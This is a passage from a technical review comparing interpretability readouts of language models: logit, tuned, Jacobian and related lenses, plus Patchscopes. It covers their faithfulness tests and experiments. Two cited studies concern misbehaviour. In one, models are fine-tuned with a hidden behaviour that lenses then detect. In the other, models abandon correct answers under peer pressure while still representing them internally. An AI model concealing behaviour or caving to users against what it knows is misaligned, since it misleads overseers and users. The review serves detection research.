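But the argument compares the lens with the whole model, not with the layer being read. Suppose layer 5 represents only the country, and the layers above it turn the United States into "dollar". A translator that maps the direction for the United States onto the direction for "dollar" would then lower the loss. One matrix can hold many such links as long as the countries' directions are nearly perpendicular. The lens would show "dollar" at layer 5 because it had learned to imitate layers 6 to 32. The training target excludes knowledge that the model lacks, but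 the lens can still lower its loss by supplying knowledge that only the later layers have.

### Whether the lens and the model depend on the same directions

A trained map can also exploit correlations that play no part in the model's computation. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. For a unit vector $v$ and a function $f$ that turns states into predictions, they define the influence of $v$ as

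$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\big)\right]$$

where $r(h, v)$ erases $v$ from the state by setting the component along it to its average over the dataset. (Setting it to zero could produce a state unlike any the model normally has.) An optimizer searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction from the model's own hidden states and measured how much the final output changed.

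At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that most influenced the lens's output also tended to most influence the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model, so the lens did not appear to depend on spurious features. The model was also somewhat sensitive to directions that the lens barely used.

Erasing a direction might change the lens's prediction and the model's output by a similar amount but in different ways, such as raising "dollar" in one and "yen" in the other. A second test, stimulus-response alignment, checks for this. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from a randomly chosen text. They call the resulting change in the lens's prediction the stimulus and the change in the model's output the response. Alignment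 is a cosine similarity between the two changes, computed on log probabilities and weighted so that rare tokens count for less. In Pythia 160M, alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and higher in later layers than in early ones. The evidence that a lens's predictions track the model's is therefore weakest in the early layers, where the two lenses differ most.

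Even a perfect score on both tests would not show whether layer 5 represents the currency or only the country. If the lens had learned to infer the currency from the country, erasing the direction for the United States would lower the probability of "dollar" in the lens's output. It would also lower that probability in the model's output, because the later layers need the country to predict the currency.

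### Early guesses and who makes them

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used tuned lenses to follow predictions through the layers of four open models as the models continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early guesses had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models start with statistical guesses and refine them as they take in more context.

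The logit lens showed the opposite. Very frequent tokens were a minority of the top predictions in the early layers, and most top predictions fell outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing to decode early states, since a jumbled output will usually be one of the tens of thousands of rarer tokens.

But a tuned lens that could extract no information from the state would also predict frequent tokens, because it would do best by always giving the model's average prediction, in which the top token is a very common one. The early predictions may therefore come from the lens and not from the model. Gupta and colleagues give three arguments against this. The first is that the tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but any lens trained this way would tend to do so. The second is that frequent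 tokens dominate only in the early layers, although every translator has the same training objective. We would also expect this if the lens predicts common words wherever it can extract little information from the state.

Their third argument is stronger. They retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so a lens relying on averages should rarely have predicted it. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

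In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses on eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. In the two largest, both with 32 billion parameters, the tuned lens ranked the model's final top prediction first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards. The logit lens almost never did so until near the last layer. The authors infer that predictive information is present from the start, in directions the unembedding matrix can't decode.

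A lens that always guessed the same token would probably score well below 20%, since even "the" makes up only 4% to 5% of text. The state must therefore contribute something, but it may be little more than the current token. "States" often follows "United", and a translator can learn many such pairs from ordinary text. A useful baseline would be a lens trained on the token vectors before any layer has changed them. If it did nearly as well, the 20% would mostly reflect how predictable text is from one word to the next, rather than what layer 1 had computed.

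### What lenses show about the use of depth

Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to test which predictions need the most layers. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. This comparison is complicated by the possibility that the lens falls back on common words. If it ranked "the" first at every early layer, then "the" would seem to be predicted early whenever it was the model's final prediction.

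This objection applies less to their results on facts. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 of Pythia 6.9B, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. The lens received the earlier tokens of the answer as part of the text, which made the later tokens easier for both the lens and the model to predict.

The best-supported finding comes from multiple-choice questions, because Gupta and colleagues also checked it without a lens. The tuned lens showed the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rising to the top ranks in the first half of the model, before the model chose between them in the second half. To test this, they replaced the hidden state at one layer of a multiple-choice question with the state at the same layer of a question about a film review's sentiment. The model still answered with a letter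 when they replaced the state in an early layer, but beyond a certain layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The lens predicted that layer well in three of the four models. It failed in Llama 3 8B, where near misses such as "neutral" appeared among the top tokens and made the change seem to come later than it did.

Lombardo and colleagues identified the directions that each layer's translator matrix changes most and measured how similar these directions are from one layer to the next. On average, similarity rises over the first 20% of layers, stays fairly level for the next 59% and falls over the last 21%. In deeper models, the middle stretch is longer, while the other two are only slightly longer. Lombardo and colleagues take this to mean that extra layers mostly help to choose among candidates already present. The boundaries between stretches come from trained lenses, but the effective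 rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions over which they spread, can be measured without a lens and follows a matching pattern of growth, stability and decline.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that current models underuse the second half of their layers, and that how much a layer depends on earlier ones doesn't seem to vary with the difficulty of the example. Easy tokens can still become readable earlier, because a lens measures when an answer can be read, not how much computation follows. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed the underuse in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but reported that its logit-lens measures were somewhat unstable.

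Some conclusions about depth hold with either lens. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied both to GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and found that accuracy rises by only 1 to 2 percentage points per layer at first and by 5 to 6 points at layers 7 to 9. Earlier research with the logit lens showed that when a prompt contains examples with wrong answers, predictions from intermediate layers can be more accurate than the final output. Belrose and colleagues reproduced this with the tuned lens in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens doesn't work.

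Other conclusions reverse when the tuned lens replaces the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues tested whether examples that Pythia 12B learned late in training also need more layers, measured by how many layers it takes for the top prediction to stop changing. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks with the tuned lens but negative on two of them with the logit lens. On one of those two, detecting duplicate questions, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

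### What a match with the output leaves out

When a tuned lens gives the model's final answer at layer 10, an affine map can predict that answer from the state. This can be useful in practice, for instance to stop computing early on easy tokens. It doesn't show that the model has settled on the answer, because later layers might still change it if the text were slightly different. Nor does it show what else the layer contains. The training target favours the final answer over any concept the model used to reach it, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. (A Patchscope that asks a frozen model to repeat the inserted token avoids a trained map, but it too looks for a single token.)

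Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information a model's hidden states carry beyond its answer. They showed three vision-language models a picture of simple objects and asked for a one-word reply on whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. Probes on the hidden states recovered almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects not mentioned in the question. The exact position of the object they asked about was harder to recover.

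Fedzechkina and colleagues then gave probes only the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at each layer. Even these scores retained much of the information about the scene, including properties the question was not about. A researcher who looked only at the top-ranked token would have seen "yes" or "no" and missed those properties.

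## Evidence from prompts with a known intermediate step

Agreement with a model's final prediction can't show whether a lens describes an early layer well, because the prediction doesn't determine what that layer should contain. Some prompts narrow this down. A model that continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" presumably works out first that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a readout that produces it has probably picked up an intermediate step.

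Gurnee and colleagues used prompts like this to compare the logit lens and the tuned lens with their Jacobian lens. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are almost the same size and differ mainly in how their matrices are obtained.

### Averaging a layer's effect on the output

A tuned lens learns which predictions tend to go with a state. The Jacobian lens is based on what a change in the state would cause. If the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the final state at the same or a later position $t'$ changes by approximately

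$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

This matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. It varies with the text because the layers above are nonlinear, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

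The lens multiplies the state by this matrix and then proceeds like the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The published code differs slightly from the formula. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), it sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, where activations are atypical.

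The currency example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose layer 5 represents only the country, with strength $a$. The later layers set the score for "America" to $0.3a$ on every text, and the score for "dollar" to $a$ on texts that ask for a currency and to zero on all others. On a prompt that asks for the currency, the derivative with respect to $a$ is 1 for "dollar" and 0.3 for "America". A Jacobian from that prompt alone would therefore give "dollar", even though layer 5 represents only the country. If one text in a hundred asks for a currency, the average derivative is 0.01 for "dollar" and still 0.3 for "America", so the lens gives "America".

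Averaging weakens links that later layers make only in particular contexts but keeps those they make in most contexts. If the later layers made "dollar" more likely whenever the United States came up, the Jacobian lens would read "dollar" at layer 5, as a tuned lens might.

Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants, such as counting only effects on the same position, counting only effects on later positions, or holding the attention patterns fixed, and got fairly similar results. Even with as few as 10 sequences of data, the lens recovered intermediate steps better than the other two lenses.

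### Color, Mars, red

Gurnee and colleagues applied all three lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded the top token at each layer, with depth scaled from 0 at the bottom of the model to 100 at the top. In one of their prompts, the answer is a colour and the intermediate step is the planet Mars. The Alignment Forum post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* has a similar prompt, "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is".

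The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared in its list at some layers, but ranked lower.

The tuned lens gives "red" at layer 38, well before the other lenses show the planet. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, and then outputs the likeliest token of that kind. If so, layer 38 may represent only that a colour comes next, and "red" may appear because it is a common colour. In that case, someone who had only the tuned lens could mistakenly conclude that the model had its answer by layer 38.

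A prompt about Neptune would help to test this. If the tuned lens still gave "red" at layer 38, it would be defaulting to a likely colour. If it gave "blue", it would have used some information about the planet, though it might have learned the link between Neptune and blue from the later layers' behaviour.

The same pattern appeared on other prompts. When the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 internally while copying an unrelated sentence, both the Jacobian lens and the logit lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers. On a protein sequence, the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of concepts, the logit lens gave mostly noise, and the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence.

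### Recovering the step or predicting the output

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for a systematic comparison. Each prompt requires at least one known single-token concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The table gives an example of each type. The arithmetic example comes from another of their experiments, and the rest come from the R-lens post, which uses similar prompts.

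| Prompt set | Example of the type | Intermediate step | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars | Modest |
| Association | A woman can't buy groceries without strangers pointing at her | fame | Modest |
| Multilingual | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small | Substantial |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21, then 42 | Substantial |
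| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog | Substantial |
| Typo | "resturant" | restaurant | Substantial |

They read each prompt at one token position. A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept is among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts it recovers. To get a single score, they plotted pass@k against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to $K$, a concept whose best rank at any layer is $r$ contributes

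$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

With $K = 1{,}000$, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, a best rank of 10 contributes 0.67, and a best rank of 100 contributes 0.33.

Accepting the concept at any layer gives each lens many chances, but random hits are rare. Across the 25 layers for which Gurnee and colleagues report results, a lens that ranked a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at random would place a given concept in its top ten at least once about 0.25% of the time. However, the rule favours lenses whose readings change from layer to layer, because a lens that gives "red" at every layer in effect gets only one chance. It also ignores whether the concept appears at the right depth.

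The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored below both other lenses. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts, which the lenses read at a full stop or a line break. The next token at those positions usually carries little information about the concept.

The order reversed when Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicts the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth. The Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, behind the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they did not design the lens to anticipate the output.

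The reading of "red" at layer 38 is consistent with Belrose and colleagues' argument about their training target, because the model later outputs "red". But the training loss may make a lens less accurate about what a layer represents. If layer 60 represents Mars and the model is about to output "red", a tuned lens that gives "Mars" has a higher loss than one that gives "red".

### The constant in the tuned lens

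In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens does. This advantage came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$ in the tuned lens's affine map, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the difference between the two lenses' predictions fell almost to zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ was changing little in these layers, since the direction the tuned lens associates with a vocabulary token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with that token's direction in the unembedding matrix.

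Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every text, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens's output doesn't depend on its input at these depths. This is probably right, but the size of the constant alone doesn't show it, since shifting a state by a constant could also make the information in it easier to read. None of the three lenses gave meaningful readings in these layers, which favours the simpler explanation that Gurnee and colleagues give.

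The result also strengthens the suspicion that the common words Gupta and colleagues saw in early layers came from the lens. However, they studied different models, and their retrained lens still often predicted "the".

### Ablating and swapping the directions

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model itself relies on the directions that each lens associates with a token. These directions are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$ for the Jacobian lens, $W_U$ for the logit lens, and $W_U A_\ell$ for the tuned lens.

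The ablation test measured how much the model's output changed when the part of the state along the intermediate concept's direction was removed. On multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. Some of this advantage comes from how the Jacobian lens is defined. It uses the directions that most affect the model's words on average, so removing one should change the output more than removing a direction chosen another way.

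The swap test is more demanding because the output has to change to a particular answer. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the directions for the original concept and its replacement, placed side by side in a matrix $V$. The coordinates of the state along them are $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swap exchanges the two coordinates and leaves the rest of the state alone:

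$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ reverses the order of the two numbers. If the state has a coordinate of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the new state has 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6 on the question about the animal that spins webs. A swap that only made the model more likely to mention ants would not have produced 6.

Across 50 such questions, swaps with the Jacobian lens gave the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with the logit lens and the tuned lens worked substantially less often in all three models, and Barez and colleagues write that these two lenses are largely useless for interventions. The ablation results suggest a smaller difference, since removing the two lenses' directions still had about half the effect of removing the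 Jacobian lens's directions.

The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap might be changing the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

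Another method also supports the order of the steps. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens ranked 21 highest at about layer 71 of Opus 4.5, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The same depths mattered for the calculation in activation patching, which replaces states with those from other prompts and does not rely on a lens.

A concept can appear in the lens without being used for the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

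### Whether Llama works through English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked in *Do Llamas Work in English?* whether Llama-2, whose training text is about 90% English, passes through English when translating between two other languages. To test this, they had to choose between lenses. One of their prompts gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" without a translation. The correct continuation is 花, and the suspected intermediate step is "flower".

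They applied the logit lens at the last position of each prompt, in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it and peaked in the last five layers. Results were similar for French, German and Russian.

Wendler and colleagues chose the logit lens because training a tuned lens would "optimize away" the intermediate English words they were looking for. A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from every state, so it would learn to decode a state for "flower" as 花. Gurnee and colleagues later observed this on a Chinese prompt, where the tuned lens showed the Chinese answer but not the English words that the other two lenses showed.

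The logit lens avoids this problem, but a reading of "flower" shows only that the state lies closer to the output direction for "flower" than to that for 花, not that the model translates into English first. Wendler and colleagues favour a different account, in which the middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie nearer to English words. The empty first half is also hard to interpret. The lens's distribution there had an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A lens that couldn't decode the states at all would give a similar result.

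When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answered 大 ("big"). Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). The model's Chinese answer therefore depends on directions identified by English words, though this would also be true if those directions represented concepts shared by both languages.

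The effect varies by model and by type of word. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) used the logit lens on longer texts and found that Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual model it tested, went through English most often, while the more multilingual Aya-23-35B did so less. In Aya and Llama-3.1-70B, determiners and prepositions rarely appeared in English first.

### How far the Jacobian lens's lead carries over

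The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) includes a prompt in which a model describes a boot hitting a ball without naming the sport. In one model, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54 at layer 42, while the logit lens gave punctuation fragments with probabilities of about 0.001. In Huginn-0125, the logit lens already gave the right word throughout, though weakly. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes of format, so it adds little when the intermediate states are already close to the output format.

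*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) compared the two lenses on four open models. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses before running the tests. A model first answered a question, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted peers then all insisted on a wrong answer, such as Rome. When the model gave in, Ni and Zou checked whether its activations still represented Spain, the country behind its original answer. They measured how often the country was in a lens's top 100 tokens and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country.

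In Qwen3.5-4B, the result was 0.85 with the Jacobian lens and 0.06 with the logit lens. The corresponding results were 0.24 and 0.05 in Gemma-4-E4B-it, and 0.22 and 0.00 in Qwen3.6-27B. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the result was only 0.03 even with the Jacobian lens.

Ni and Zou's choice of layers favoured the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, because they selected layers where it had beaten the logit lens on separate development questions. They chose the layers for Gemma without using the logit lens, and the two lenses were nearly equal there, at 0.82 and 0.78, when the model answered alone.

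The Jacobian lens's lead also depended on the top-100 cut-off. Without it, the logit lens ranked the original country above the unrelated one about as well as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma. Much of what the logit lens appeared to miss was therefore in its ranking, but below the top 100.

In an informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium, the Jacobian lens predicted the model's next token worse than the logit lens at 33 of 34 layers, even after being refitted on more text. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' own result for next-token prediction, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens after the next one, which is harder to explain because this lens averages over effects on later positions. The replication did not test intermediate steps, so it doesn't show whether the Jacobian lens would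 recover them in GPT-2.

### What the Jacobian lens misses

The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept that takes several tokens appears only in pieces. It showed "black" for blackmail and "phot" for photosynthesis. Gurnee and colleagues built a substitute called the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each word, averaged the model's states at the end of those passages, and derived the direction that best separates them from the states for other words.

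This lens recovered concepts of one to four tokens about equally well. But in early layers it sometimes gave the final answer instead of the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two methods, which both fit a linear predictor of the model's output.

Single-token concepts can also be missing from the lens, even when the model is using them. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a text with a fixed line width, it broke the line at about the right column, which requires some measure of the line's length, but no number appeared in the lens. When asked how long the line was, the model answered correctly and numbers appeared at many positions. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks it. Reconstructions from a small number of Jacobian-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the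 variance in activations.

The lens is also noisy in about the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain little that can be put into words, or errors may build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. The R-lens tests the second possibility. It computes the matrix in almost the same way but treats some nonlinear parts of the network as constant during the backward pass, which limits the build-up of errors.

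The R-lens post reports that, on the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first shows it at layer 14. The R-lens recovered more intermediate steps than the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest of each of two types. The post concludes that the early layers contain the kind of concepts the Jacobian lens is meant to detect.

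The evidence for that is incomplete. At layer 2, the state at "sushi" may hold little more than the word itself, and a matrix that summarizes the later layers can link "sushi" to "Japan". The post also reports that, in all but two smaller models, removing the R-lens's directions from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions. But that would happen whether the early layers represented Japan or only information the later layers need to compute it. The result shows that the noise came at least partly from the lens, but it doesn't establish when the model computes "Japan".

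### Filtering the Jacobian and fitting it to labelled tasks

Other repairs change what goes into the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes keeping only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians and treating the rest as noise. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), keeping the top 20% improved recovery of intermediate concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B and revealed some of them at earlier layers.

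The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced in 2026, goes further. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately within each. It then combines the eight matrices into one:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ can be negative and are chosen so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps. In one task, the model must give the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, and the lens should show the intermediate step, the heart. Clusters whose Jacobians give incoherent readings get small or negative weights. The backward pass uses the same kind of correction as the R-lens.

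Petrowitsch and colleagues compared lenses on a different task, in which they fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B to show a hidden behaviour, such as bringing up whales. They used each lens to turn the changes in the model's weights into ranked lists of words. For the whale model, the highest-ranked whale-related word had a median rank across layers of 48 with the logit lens, 7 with the Jacobian lens and 2.5 with the J++-lens. When they combined the layers into one list, the ranks were 28, 43 and 1. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on the combined list because it also ranked the same unrelated words highly at many layers. A word that keeps appearing across layers may therefore reflect a bias of the Jacobian lens rather than a concept that the model maintains.

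The J++-lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings for weight changes, but results were mixed for differences in activations. These tasks were unrelated to the labelled examples used to fit the lens, so the gains on weight changes can't come from having seen the answers. Tests on intermediate steps are less independent of the fitting, which rewards the lens for finding that kind of concept. The J++-lens has only eight fitted weights per layer, far too few to store a table of answers, but they can favour clusters whose Jacobians link a description to the thing it describes. If the J++-lens shows "heart" at an earlier layer than the Jacobian lens does, that layer may represent the heart, or the fitted weights may have strengthened a link that the later layers supply.

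## Evidence from patching activations into a frozen model

Unlike a lens, a Patchscope can produce a reading in a whole sentence, and in its basic form it needs no training. But as the currency example showed, the frozen model may compute the answer itself, so a correct reading may be weak evidence about the layer the activation came from.

### How a Patchscope works

Ghandeharioun and colleagues define the procedure so that researchers can vary each part separately:

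1. The inspected model processes a source prompt, such as a sentence about the United States. The researcher records the hidden state $h_i^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, here the token "States".
2. A map $f$ converts the state into a format that suits the decoder. If the decoder is a copy of the inspected model, $f$ usually leaves the state unchanged.
3. The decoder processes a separate prompt, such as "The currency of x is", up to a receiving layer $\ell^*$.
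4. The converted state replaces the decoder's own state at position $i^*$, the position of the "x".
5. The decoder runs its remaining layers and generates text.

In symbols, with a bar for the decoder's states, the replacement is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

The logit lens is a Patchscope in which $f$ leaves the state unchanged and the receiving layer is the last one, so the separate prompt has no effect. If $f$ is instead a trained affine map, the result is the tuned lens.

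Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a very similar method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time. They ask the decoder to summarize a message and put the hidden state where the message would be. In their main experiments, on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, the prompt has five copies of a placeholder, and the state replaces all five at layer 3.

A decoder that has written "Mount Everest" may add "is a popular tourist attraction" just because that is a likely continuation. To detect this, Chen and colleagues give each generated token $t_i$ a relevancy score, where $I$ is the prompt and $t_{<i}$ is the text generated so far:

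$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

If the words about tourism are just as likely without the hidden state, they score near zero, so the score identifies text that doesn't depend on the state. But it can't distinguish a state that represents "dollar" from one that represents only the United States, because either would make "dollar" more likely.

Chen and colleagues also tested their method on stories generated by TextWorld, a platform for text-based games. The decoder had to choose which of two conditions an object was in at the end of a story. It was right about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and roughly matched a linear probe trained on 100 examples. The answers depend on the story, so the decoder can't get them from general knowledge. The state must therefore have carried some information about the story, though perhaps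 only enough for the decoder to infer the answer.

### Predicting the next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested whether a Patchscope could recover a model's next-token prediction from an intermediate state. Their "token identity" prompt contains a few random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, and ends with a token whose state they replace with the intermediate state, at the layer it came from. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this prompt matched the model's top prediction more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, it did about as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens.

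Their "tuned lens", however, is a linear regression that predicts the final hidden state from the intermediate one, whereas the original by Belrose and colleagues is trained to match the model's output probabilities. A regression can lower its error by fitting high-variance components that hardly affect the next token.

The regression also had little data. Three of the four models have a hidden size of 5,120, so it had to estimate 5,121 coefficients for each component of the final state from 10,000 examples. With normally distributed data, having so few examples would roughly double the squared error on new text compared with a fit to unlimited data. The original tuned lens might have done considerably better.

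The comparison with the logit lens doesn't have this problem, but the Patchscope has an obvious advantage because a state from layer 10 still passes through layer 11 and all the layers above it, as in the original run but without the original text. The result suggests that the layers after layer 10 often need little more from the earlier words to complete the prediction, though it doesn't show that the model has already made the prediction at layer 10.

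The prompt also affects the results. In LLaMA2 13B, different sets of random tokens performed similarly, especially in the upper layers, but a prompt with padding instead of the repeated tokens generally did worse.

### Extracting attributes

The second experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took states at the last token of a name in ordinary sentences, inserted them into prompts such as "The largest city in x", and checked whether the decoder gave the right answer. They compared the decoder's accuracy with that of a logistic regression probe trained separately on each layer. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the layers the states came from.

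| Attribute | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1% | 48.1% |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| General category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

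The Patchscope did significantly better than the probe on 6 of 12 tasks, the first six in the table, and significantly worse only on object categories. But the probe had to learn its answers from each task's examples, and half the tasks had fewer than 40, so in many cases the right answer may never have appeared in its training data. Companies rarely share a chief executive, for example, so a probe tested on a new company would have no label for its executive. The probe scored zero on seven further tasks, including capital cities, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues left out of the main comparison. GPT-J, by contrast, had learned the names of executives and capitals in pretraining.

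The lack of labels can't explain the results for phases of matter, where the usual answers are solid, liquid and gas. There the Patchscope benefited from a generous scoring rule, which accepted a correct answer from any receiving layer. With so few possible answers, a decoder could often name the right one by guessing.

### Whether early layers already hold the facts

The Patchscope outperformed the probe most consistently on states from early layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder's own computation may supply the facts, so this result doesn't establish that early layers already hold facts that a linear probe can't read.

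A decoder can answer correctly even when the patched activation contains very little. Suppose a researcher takes the vector for "Japan" from before the first layer and uses it to replace the vector for "x", also before the first layer, in "The currency of x is". This is the same as typing "Japan" into the prompt, so the decoder will probably answer "yen", although the inspected model has not yet computed anything. Moving a state from layer 3 to layer 3 is only slightly different, because the decoder can still use nearly all its layers to retrieve the currency.

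Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only examples that GPT-J answered correctly when asked in text, so the decoder could already produce the facts. An early state therefore only had to contain enough information to identify the subject. When the subject's name spanned several tokens, the state at the last token must have included enough information from the earlier ones for the decoder to identify the subject.

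Later receiving layers give a stricter test because they leave the decoder less computation. Accuracy was lower there, as expected if the decoder were retrieving the facts itself. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues offer another explanation, that the placeholder "x" interferes when the state is inserted late. Scoring only the first generated token would rule out this interference in their prompts, where "x" comes last. Even then, a state inserted late has fewer layers in which to pick up the question from the preceding words. Low accuracy at late receiving layers is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from the state.

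### How a name takes shape

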